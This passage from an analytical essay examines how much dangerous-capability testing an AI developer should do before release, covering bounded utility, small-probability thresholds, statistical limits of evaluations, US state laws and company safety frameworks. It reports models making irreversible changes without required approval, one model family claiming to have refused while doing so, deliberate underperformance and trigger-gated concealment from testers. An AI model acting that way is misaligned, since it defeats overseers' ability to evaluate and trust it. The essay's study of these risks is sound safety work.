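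A ceiling that counts only people alive today may be the most defensible one for public policy. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on all future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so they conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. That gives a government a reason to choose the lower ceiling, but it doesn't show that extinction would cause no further loss.

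### The price of bounded utility

Unlike bounded utility, a factual ceiling requires no unusual view about what matters, because it can count every death in full. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit on value, because extra years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up. Likewise, the millionth victim of a catastrophe presumably suffers as much as the first.

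A defender of the limit can reply that it describes an attitude to risk, not how bad suffering is. Expected utility theory allows this, because it does not require utility to be proportional to value. But this attitude is hard to defend. Suppose again that K is $1 trillion, with dollars standing for amounts of moral value. The developer would then prefer a gamble with a 98% chance of losing $10,000 trillion and a 2% chance of losing nothing to a certain loss of $100 trillion.

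Bounded utility also violates Wilkinson's principle of Scale Independence. With the same K, the developer would accept a certain loss of $1 billion to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200 billion. If both losses were 1,000 times larger, the developer would instead prefer a 1% chance of losing $200 trillion to a certain loss of $1 trillion.

A higher K would confine these odd choices to larger catastrophes. With K at $82,000 trillion, the developer would make the expected choice in both cases. But a higher K also allows a larger expected loss, and on a slow detection curve it can require far more testing, so the limit may do little to reduce the testing bill.

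Unlikely possibilities can dominate a decision even when utility is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was equally good. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would help a few people, but only if a conspiracy had hidden a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the upper limit on utility, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy may therefore have the higher expected utility, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

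Tarsney shows that something similar can happen with the risk of human extinction. If extinction is unlikely and the future would otherwise be very good, a guaranteed benefit will probably go to a world already near the upper limit, where it can add little. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can then be worth more than the guaranteed benefit.

Suppose that survival would lead to 1,000 trillion good lives and extinction to none, and let the utility of V lives be V/(V + 1 trillion), which can never reach 1. Suppose also that we could save a million extra people for certain, and that they would live out their lives even if extinction followed. If the risk of extinction is 1%, saving them is worth about as much as reducing that risk by one in 100 million, from 1% to 0.999999%. Any larger reduction would be better than saving the million people.

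Someone who valued every life equally and without limit would let a million people die to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. At a 1% risk of extinction, someone with bounded utility would give the certain benefit of saving those million people ten times as much weight as the first person does. But if the risk were only 0.01%, the person with bounded utility would make the trade for a reduction of about one in ten billion, and so would be more willing than the first person to let the million die.

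## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A developer who uses small-probability discounting treats any probability below some threshold θ as zero when making a decision. This changes the probabilities, whereas a bounded scale of value limits how much the worst outcomes can count. The developer can therefore ignore a catastrophe of any size, even an infinite one, if its probability is below θ.

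In February 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg gamble, wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. By 1728 he had admitted, in a letter to Cramer translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), that nobody can determine how small a probability must be before it counts as nothing.

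He tried to infer a threshold from people's behaviour. In the version he discussed, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and he assumed that no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play. He reasoned that such a person must regard prizes of 32 coins or more as impossible. Those prizes have a combined probability of 1 in 32, so he ignored any prize with a probability of 1 in 32 or less and valued the game at 2 coins. In 1732 he started from the same assumption but included the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1 in 32, and got 2.5 coins.

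The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore small enough probabilities, because any rule for a practical activity has to tolerate some error. Monton argued in 2019 that people should ignore them, and named the practice Nicolausian discounting. His main reason is that people live only once. Someone who takes a long shot millions of times can expect the rare wins to make up for the losses, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose.

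### The threshold as a stopping rule

For a very large loss, discounting tells the developer to test until the residual probability, πS(n), falls below θ, and then stop, whatever L is. On the exponential detection curve, the stopping point is

n = (1/λ) ln(π/θ)

If θ is one in a million, this is about 92 units, which would cost $4.6 million. The power law with a = 1 and s = 10 requires about 100,000 units, which would cost $5 billion, or ten times the value of release. Spending the full value of release, $500 million, on testing would leave a residual probability of about one in 100,000. With the 5% floor, the residual probability never falls below 0.05%, which is 500 times the threshold, so testing could never stop under this rule. The developer would have to withhold the model or find better methods.

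Discounting doesn't change the stopping point for smaller losses. Monton's version drops outcomes with negligible probability and maximises expected utility over the rest, so a developer facing a $1 billion loss would still stop after 30 units. On the exponential curve, once the loss reaches about $200 billion, the threshold determines the stopping point, which no longer rises with the size of the loss.

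The sharp cut-off has the odd effect of giving very different values to nearly equal reductions in the probability of a miss. Suppose the loss is $1,000 trillion. The 93rd unit of testing lowers the probability by about one in ten million, but because this takes it below the threshold, the unit's value under the rule is the entire remaining expected loss of about $1 billion. The 94th unit lowers the probability by almost as much but has no value under the rule.

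Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects several proposed thresholds. The table shows how much testing each would require.

| Threshold | Basis | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon: the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | 46 units, $2.3 million | 990 units, $50 million |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet: how much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | 73 units, $3.6 million | 14,500 units, $720 million |
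| 1 in 1 million | The running example | 92 units, $4.6 million | 100,000 units, $5 billion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton: willingness to pay $50 for the St. Petersburg gamble | 306 units, $15 million | 200 trillion units, $10 million trillion |

A developer could adopt even Monton's threshold and spend only $15 million under the exponential curve, but under the power law the choice of threshold determines whether the developer can release the model.

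Nobody has found a good way to choose the threshold. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) describes how some risk managers compare a new risk with the background risks that people already face. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in any century is about one in 1.5 million. A developer might therefore argue that humanity has always lived with a risk of one in a million. Critics reply that background risks vary between times and places, and that people do not always ignore them.

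Choosing θ also amounts to choosing L. A threshold of one in a million leads to the same amount of testing as the original rule with a loss of $500 billion on the exponential curve, or $5,000 trillion on the power law. A developer who adopts the threshold to avoid estimating the loss is therefore still assuming one implicitly, and its size depends on how hard the capability is to find.

Kosonen adds that any threshold either allows some objectionable choices or rules out some acceptable ones. Someone who used Monton's threshold and put no limit on value would still give up any certain benefit for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough one. That seems no more reasonable than doing so at slightly longer odds.

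### Splitting one threat into many

The simplest kind of discounting ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, so the resulting choice depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Martin Smith imagines wanting to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If the threshold is one in 15,000, the risk of releasing asbestos is too large to ignore. But the risk of releasing each kind is one in 20,000, so a person who lists the two separately may ignore both and drill.

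A developer could do the same with a dangerous capability by splitting the 1% chance that it is present into 20,000 equally likely scenarios, each with its own target and method of attack. Each scenario would have a probability of one in 2 million, which is below the threshold, so the developer would not have to test at all.

Always using the finest description is worse. The drill might release plaster, wood or concrete in millions of slightly different mixtures, each very improbable. If the person ignores every one, no outcomes remain and the expected utility is undefined. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, conclude that following a threshold will either mean ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information.

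Discounting states of the world instead of outcomes has the same weakness, because someone can divide states just as finely. Kosonen suggests grouping outcomes that are equally good or bad. This solves the asbestos case, but it helps less with a capability that could cause any amount of harm between $1 billion and $1 trillion, since each exact amount is very improbable.

Smith has another objection, which grouping does not answer. Suppose someone loads one bullet into one of a huge number of revolvers, chooses a revolver at random, spins its cylinder and fires it at an innocent person. With enough revolvers, this is less likely to kill someone than a short drive to the pharmacy is. Most people would make the drive to relieve a friend's headache, but would not fire a revolver for that purpose, however many revolvers there were.

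Smith argues that a death on the drive would be abnormal, because something would have to go badly wrong, whereas firing the loaded chamber would be as normal as any other result. He therefore proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, given the evidence, rather than those that are merely improbable. It is unclear how this would apply to a missed capability. Models have repeatedly proved more capable than early tests suggested, so a miss after light testing would not be especially abnormal.

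### Adding up the risk across releases

Small risks accumulate even when nobody splits them deliberately. If a company releases 1,000 models, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Buffon's threshold would have allowed the company to ignore a risk just below that size at every release. Lowering the threshold to one in a million cuts the combined risk to about 0.1%. Keeping the combined risk below one in a million would require a threshold of one in a billion for each release. Meeting that threshold takes 161 units of testing per model on the exponential curve, and about 100 million units, costing $5 trillion, on the power law.

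The releases may not be independent. If the company uses the same tests each time, one blind spot could cause it to miss the same capability in many models. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be lower than 9.5%, but several might happen together.

The original expected-loss rule accounts for risk that accumulates across models without any adjustment. A company that tests 1,000 models for 30 units each has about a 39% chance of at least one billion-dollar loss. The rule already includes this risk as $500,000 of expected loss for each model, or $500 million in total. A threshold applied to each model separately leaves out all the risk that remains below it.

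The problem is harder when the risks belong to different decision-makers. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. The asteroid would almost certainly miss if every operator tried to stop it, but it will almost certainly hit if each ignores its tiny chance of success and saves the small cost of trying. Developers might behave the same way if each thought its own contribution to the total risk was negligible.

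If the threshold applied to all companies' models together, how much testing a company should do would depend on how many models other companies release, including companies it cannot influence and may know nothing about. Someone would also have to decide which companies, and how many years of releases, to count.

Dividing a risk among its possible victims has a similar effect. In another of Kosonen's examples, a person celebrates by shooting into the air above a crowd. The bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. Since everyone also enjoys a few seconds of excitement, the shot seems good for each of them.

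### Dominated choices and money pumps

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities can lead people to choose plainly worse options. In the simplest case, someone who treats a tiny chance of winning as zero sees no difference between a free lottery ticket and no ticket, even though the ticket can only help.

A developer who ignores any chance of a miss below a threshold would see no difference between a testing plan that leaves a one in 2 million chance and an equally expensive plan that leaves one in 2 billion, if both fall below the threshold. Barrington adds in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that someone who ignores small probabilities is indifferent between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a much worse one. They will also refuse every bet on the outcome they ignore, so the developer would not pay even a dollar for a way to shut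 the model down if the catastrophe began.

One remedy is to use the ignored outcomes only to break ties. The developer would then choose the plan that leaves the smaller risk, but not if it cost even a cent more.

Kosonen notes that tie-breaking does not remove every violation. Suppose one model causes no harm if a fair coin lands heads and $1 million of harm if it lands tails. A second model also causes no harm on heads, but on tails it causes one of a billion equally likely amounts of harm, all above $1 billion. Each amount has a probability of one in 2 billion, so the rule ignores them all and treats the second model as harmless. The developer therefore chooses the second model, with no tie to break, even though it is never better than the first and is far worse half the time.

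Pruss (2023) describes a related oddity, in which a terrible deal becomes a good one if there is only a tiny chance of getting it. Suppose a deal offers a 75% chance of gaining $1 million and a 25% chance of losing $1 trillion. The developer should refuse it. If the developer is instead offered a one in 500,000 chance of receiving that deal, the probability of the gain is 1.5 in a million, which is above the threshold, and the probability of the loss is 0.5 in a million, which is below it. Under the rule, the developer ignores the loss and should accept. Pruss argues that cases like this will arise for any reasonable rule that completely neglects probabilities below some point.

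Mixing risks in this way also exposes a discounter to money pumps, which are series of choices that leave someone worse off for certain. Suppose a developer has a contract for a safeguard that will cost $10,000 if a regulator approves the model, and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance of approval. If the regulator approves, releasing the model without the safeguard would carry a 5 in a million risk of a $1 trillion loss.

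Before the regulator decides, the overall risk of going without the safeguard is only 0.5 in a million. The developer ignores this risk and considers only the contract's expected cost of $1,000, so it pays $500 to cancel. If the regulator approves, the risk rises above the threshold and the developer pays another $500 to restore the contract. If the regulator does not approve, the developer has spent $500 for no benefit. Either way, it would have done better to keep the contract.

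A developer who foresaw this change of mind could refuse to cancel. But Kosonen thinks money pumps of this type may be among the hardest problems for every version of discounting. They work because discounting violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both depend on the same unrelated event.

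### Tails and quantiles

Tail discounting avoids several of these problems. It ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. One version replaces each ignored outcome with the nearest one that remains. Splitting a threat into thousands of scenarios makes no difference, because the rule applies to their combined probability.

Replacing the worst outcomes in this way can also make an infinite expected loss finite. The original rule had no stopping point for the Pareto loss with α = 1 and a minimum of $1 billion. If the developer replaces the worst one-in-a-million outcomes, testing stops after 48 units on the exponential curve, and with a threshold of one in a billion, it stops after 55. The threshold matters far less here than it did as a simple target for the residual probability, because it affects only the most extreme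 harms.

This works only while the catastrophe is in the extreme tail. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, points out that if a catastrophe already has a substantial probability, tail discounting gives full weight to even a tiny change in it. Suppose other companies' models create a 1% chance of the same $1,000 trillion catastrophe, and releasing one more model might raise that to 1.0001%. Neither figure is below the threshold, so the developer has to test for 168 units, as it would if it maximised expected value.

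The developer could consider only the harm from its own model, but victims care little about who causes a catastrophe, and this can lead to the dominated choices described earlier.

Tarsney considers quantile discounting the most natural way to ignore small differences in probability. It compares two options' outcomes at each percentile, such as the median or the 99th, and ignores any advantage that covers too narrow a range of percentiles. A rise in the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 1.0001% affects only a millionth of the range, so the developer may ignore it even if the catastrophe is already fairly likely.

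The drawback of quantile discounting is that it leads to circular preferences. It allows the series of choices described earlier, in which a developer skips a million tests one at a time and ends up no better off than when it began.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, identifies the same two dangers with a different argument. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet none seems safe to ignore. A discounter therefore needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep. Cibinel argues that the procedure will either produce fanatical choices as bad as those of standard decision theory or lead to circular preferences.

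### A defence from the limits of evidence

The best argument for a threshold may rest on the limits of what people can know. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes known chances from uncertain beliefs. A fair coin has a known chance of landing tails 50 times in a row, and it is hard to see why anyone should treat that chance as zero. The probability that a stranger has magic powers is different, because no evidence could show whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

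Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres. The ruler can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, if evidence about a rare event cannot distinguish its probability from zero, a person may be entitled to treat that probability as zero.

This gives the threshold a basis in the evidence, although someone still has to decide how clear a difference must be. It also explains why the rules seem to change at very low probabilities. Maximising expected utility is still the right aim there, but people lack the information to pursue it.

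The defence works best for the developer's $1,000 trillion scenario, whose probability might be one in ten million or one in a billion. Monton argues that people should not base major decisions on such estimates when a tiny adjustment to them would reverse the decision. A developer also cannot accurately weigh the equally remote scenarios that favour the opposite decision.

This approach works less well for the probability that the model has the capability. Evidence that cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero usually cannot distinguish it from one in 100,000 either. The developer may be justified in treating these probabilities alike, but that is not a reason to assume the lowest one.

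Rethink Priorities accepts much of this. It gives the example of a missile that has somewhere between no chance and a 1 in 900 million chance of stopping an asteroid that would otherwise destroy humanity. Rounding the chance down to zero seems reckless, because building a useless missile only wastes some money, while failing to build a useful one could let the asteroid destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that people facing such a choice may pick a higher probability from the range for practical reasons. A developer deciding whether to run another cheap and safe test is in a similar position, so the defence of ignoring small probabilities gives the developer little reason to stop.

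### Whether tests can show that the threshold has been met

So far, the developer has known the detection curve. In practice, it has to learn from the tests how rare success might be. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no successes in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than about

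3/N

Showing that the success rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million attempts without a success. If each attempt cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network did, 3 million attempts would cost about $500 million, which is the whole value of release. Running 1,000 at a time, they would take more than five years.

Even three million failures would not meet the developer's threshold. Suppose the developer starts with a 1% probability that the success rate is one in a million and a 99% probability that it is zero. Three million failures would reduce the 1% to one in 2,000. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 9.2 million failures.

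A low success rate may also be dangerous if enough people use the model. At a rate of one in a million, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The 3/N bound applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. If every run lacks the same necessary tool, more runs will not help.

Tests often involve only one run or a few, which can miss behaviour that is not rare. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models 2,128 times on office tasks in a simulated company and compared the company's databases before and after each run. One task required the model to get approval from an advisory board before making an irreversible change. Models from all six families tested sometimes made the change without approval.

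No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the development set, Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes produced damage. On average, a single run of one of these would have shown no damage 80% of the time. In a smaller set of five combinations, the figure was 57.5%, though Khurdi considers that set too small to confirm the result. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the unapproved change on 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

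One family of models sometimes made the change but wrote that it had refused. A tester who read only the transcripts would have recorded those runs as safe. More runs would not correct that mistake, because the tester would misread them the same way.

Forecasting from smaller tests would not be enough. The forecasts in the 2025 work on rare dangerous answers from Claude models extended to only 90,000 queries, and millions are needed here.

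In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study the mathematical limits on what evaluators can certify with a finite set of tests when they can question a model but cannot look inside it. If the evaluators know how tasks will arise in use, they can estimate any model's average performance from random samples. For m unrelated settings, the number of samples needed to estimate performance in all of them to within ε grows at least in proportion to m/ε². The number can be much smaller if the settings overlap enough for one set of tests to cover them all.

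Guarantees about every possible input are far harder to establish, because a model can behave perfectly on everything the evaluators try and make all its errors elsewhere. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some broad classes of model, the number of tests needed to reliably tell a perfect model from one with a small number of errors grows exponentially with input length.

Suppose a model reveals a dangerous ability only when the prompt contains one particular code out of 2^40, or about a trillion. Testing three million random codes would have less than a 3 in a million chance of including the right one. The 3/N bound would still be correct for randomly chosen prompts, but it would not apply to an attacker who knew the code.

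This result describes the worst case. Most skills probably do not depend on a secret code, and a model that can break into one network can usually break into similar ones. But a developer who wants to rule out deliberate concealment at odds of a million to one needs more than clean test results. The proof does not cover methods that examine the model's internal workings or use other knowledge of how its behaviour on one input relates to its behaviour on the rest.

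### When the risk argument itself is wrong

Very low estimates have a further weakness, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg analysed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated probability is really the probability of an event if the calculation is sound. The theory behind it might be false, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

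P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

When a safety argument gives a disaster a very low probability, most of the total risk can come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for which physicists had calculated an extremely small risk of disaster. They concluded that the chance of an error in the safety argument could be far larger than the calculated risk, not that the collider was dangerous.

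In the running example, 92 clean units on the exponential curve leave a residual probability of one in a million. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed in a way that makes the tests worthless. If it is flawed, the probability of a missed capability is still 1%, so this possibility adds one in 100,000 to the residual probability, for a total of about 11 in a million. The possible flaw therefore adds ten times as much risk as the developer calculated.

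More testing of the same kind therefore cannot reduce the chance of missing a capability below the chance that a flaw in the test hides it. Independent checks might, especially if another team uses different methods and does not share the first team's assumptions. Mistakes in complex tests are common enough to take seriously. The wrong router setting in AISI's simulated network made the attack easier, but a different mistake could have made a capable model fail.

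To meet a threshold of one in a million, the developer would have to put the chance of such a flaw in its argument at no more than one in 10,000, even if testing were free and unlimited. To meet Monton's threshold, it would have to put that chance at no more than one in 20 trillion.

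## Finite testing requirements in law and company frameworks

Developers have to stop testing at some point, even though nobody has settled the size of the loss, the detection curve or the right threshold. In practice they follow laws, company policies and statistical rules that instead specify something easier to set, such as a number of casualties or an attacker's budget.

### Casualty and damage figures

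Three US states have passed laws about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

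New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*, use the same figures. California's law is already in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier version of SB 53 that set the casualty figure at more than 100 people. New York's original law also used 100, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows. An amendment in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition. SB 53's findings explain why the state wants more transparency, but not why legislators chose 50 people or $1 billion.

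If legislators thought the two limits equally bad, they valued each casualty at $20 million, twice the $10 million per life used earlier to set a ceiling on the loss. The original figure of 100 people would have given exactly $10 million per casualty, but the match may be a coincidence, since the laws count serious injuries as well as deaths.

Both figures are minimums, and the laws set no upper limit on the loss. The definition therefore covers both a cyberattack that destroys slightly more than $1 billion of property and a pandemic that kills everyone. In the basic model, a developer who treated $1 billion as the loss itself would stop after 30 units on the exponential curve. One who treated it as the minimum of a Pareto distribution would stop after 54 units if α were 1.1, and would have no stopping point if α were 1.

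The word "material" may do more to keep testing finite. It lets a developer leave out remote risks, much as small-probability discounting does, but the definition sets no probability threshold. The definition also covers only single incidents, not harm that accumulates across them, so a model that carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $10 million each would cause $10 billion of losses without meeting it.

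California's and New York's laws both state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The phrase describes the legislators' intent and does not create a separate duty. Read literally, it would mean 1,000 times as much effort for a loss 1,000 times as large. Under the basic model, that much effort is needed only if returns to testing shrink very slowly. On the exponential curve, 69 more units of testing are enough.

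California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. This review doesn't include the definition of a catastrophe, so nobody has to reconsider the $1 billion figure as evidence about harm from AI builds up. New York's regulator has a broader task, because its annual report, starting in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law.

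### Duties to publish and follow a framework

The three laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether its models reach them, uses outside evaluators and responds to the results. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

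The laws let each company decide how much testing to do, so a company can complete these duties whatever it believes about the loss. The committee's final analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer that planned to run five units of testing could comply as easily as one that planned to run 500. A developer could also cut the number later if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

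The laws do penalise a company that breaks its own promises. In New York the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the running example, 30 units of testing cost $1.5 million, so a developer that promised them and ran none would save more than the maximum fine for a first violation. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation might cost it far more. Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely.

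From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the other states do not. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois bill as it stood before final passage, requires auditors to examine the company's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with its duties. It also bars the company from making the auditor's pay depend on the results. The audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but a company that promised very little testing could still pass.

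The European Union gives its regulator more influence over the content of company frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. This duty still concerns process, and a company can fulfil it without quantifying the loss from a missed capability.

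Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a stricter duty. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, there are three main assumptions:

- The testers have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the real, more complex one.
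- The testers have elicited the model's abilities adequately.

These are all assumptions about the detection curve, especially about whether it has a floor. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, the company would have to halt development.

This proposal also works without a value for L, but it probably would not lead to release after a finite amount of testing. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, particularly for models that might cause harm on their own. If they are right, the proposal would immediately stop development of the most advanced models, no matter how many tests the developer had run.

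### What company frameworks fix

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

One group of criteria asks companies to state their risk tolerance, the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Publishing one would commit a company to a maximum residual probability for a given size of loss. Every company scored below 25% on these criteria. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Some companies judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

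The scoring criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so a low score partly means that a company did not follow that proposal. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' documents, not their practices, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its framework. But their argument for explicit tolerances doesn't depend on the scores. A company without an explicit tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the precautions it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily tell when that level has risen.

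OpenAI's framework sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. These levels define what testers should look for but not how thoroughly. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

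OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests one way to act before testing is complete. After only a few days of internal results and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that always treated such doubt as a positive result would be choosing to set π to 1, and could then stop testing for the capability and spend the money on safeguards.

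In the running example, safeguards that failed once in 2,000 times would leave the same 0.05% risk as 30 clean units of testing. The developer would save $1.5 million if the safeguards were as cheap as the basic model assumes, though Astra's cost more. The acceptable failure rate also depends on L, so relying on safeguards moves the problem of an extreme loss from the tests to the safeguards.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on common practice among the industry body's member developers, describes a more gradual method with three types of assessment. The least demanding compares the new model with an older one already judged safe by the developer. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer can stop there. If not, the developer can test whether the model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. The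 most demanding assessment simulates much of the harmful project from start to finish, with some participants using the model and others working without it.

A developer that stops after the first step takes its estimate of π from an earlier decision. That is reasonable if people have used the older model widely without serious harm. But if testers underestimated the older model, they may repeat the mistake with the new one. The Forum also warns that new abilities, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even in a model with lower benchmark scores. It sets no general amount of testing for any step, and acknowledges that limited resources influence which methods developers choose.

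### Matching a plausible attacker

A developer can also base the amount of testing on what an attacker could afford. AISI and Redwood Research both compare testers with the people who might misuse a model. If attackers could spend at most $1.5 million, the developer would run 30 units of testing at $50,000 each and then stop, however large the loss from a missed capability might be.

This fixes n directly, and unlike the $1 billion in the state laws, the number is chosen for a reason: eliciting more than any attacker could attempt would reveal abilities that no attacker could use. Barnett and Thiergart think this kind of argument may work for misuse, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack. They can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access through the company's servers.

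Matching an attacker's effort does not remove the risk, because the attacker may be luckier. Suppose the attacker's methods are exactly as good as the testers'. An attacker with m units of effort then in effect continues the search from where the testers stopped, and the probability that the attacker finds a capability they missed is

π[S(n) − S(n + m)]

The table shows this probability when the developer spends as much as the attacker (n = m). The budgets are illustrative, and the power law has a = 1 and s = 10.

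| Attacker's budget | Units of testing to match it | Risk left, exponential | Risk left, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10 | 0.23% | 0.17% |
| $1.5 million | 30 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| $50 million | 1,000 | negligible | 0.005% |
| $5 billion | 100,000 | negligible | 0.00005% |

The risk depends on the attacker's budget and the detection curve, not on the loss L, so the method gives a finite answer even when the expected loss is infinite. But the developer therefore accepts the same remaining risk whether a miss would cost $1 billion or $1,000 trillion. Matching a $1.5 million attacker under the power law leaves about a 1 in 900 chance of a successful attack, which few people would accept if the attack could start a pandemic.

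The relevant budget is also the combined effort of everyone who might try. If 1,000 people could each spend 10 units, they could spend 10,000 in total. Under the power law, 10 units of testing would leave a risk of about 0.5% from the whole group, three times the risk from one person. Matching the group's combined effort would cost $500 million, the whole value of release.

Well-funded states are even harder to match. Matching a $5 billion programme would cost ten times the value of release, although better access to the model might let the developer do the same work for less. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers may not think of every method of attack that a state would. More repetitions of the methods they know would not help.

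The method fails for a model that anyone can download, because the testers lose their advantage in access and attackers can keep working for years with techniques that do not exist yet. As m grows without limit, S(n + m) falls to zero, or to the floor if the curve has one. Without a floor, the risk becomes πS(n), the residual probability in the basic model. The attacker's budget then no longer limits the testing, and the developer again needs another reason to stop.

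No human attacker planned the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI had no attacker's budget to match in its testing. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a model might act on its own, testers have to get close to the limit of its abilities. Testers could fail because they do not know the best methods or because the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no clear way to justify a claim that testers have reached that limit.

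### Stopping when an estimate is precise

AISI's optstop software decides when further repetitions of a test would add little. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works. As results come in, the software calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a chosen probability, 97% by default. If the interval runs from a lower limit θL to an upper limit θU, testing stops when

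θU − θL < δ

With δ at 0.05, the software stops once the interval is less than five percentage points wide. It can also stop if the width has levelled off. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to the model's average across a group of tasks.

Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, which combined three ways of scoring answers with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had 200 tasks, or slightly fewer in one case, with ten attempts at each. The software ran every planned trial but recorded where it would have stopped. On average, stopping there would have saved 81% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points. The largest change was 2.2 points.

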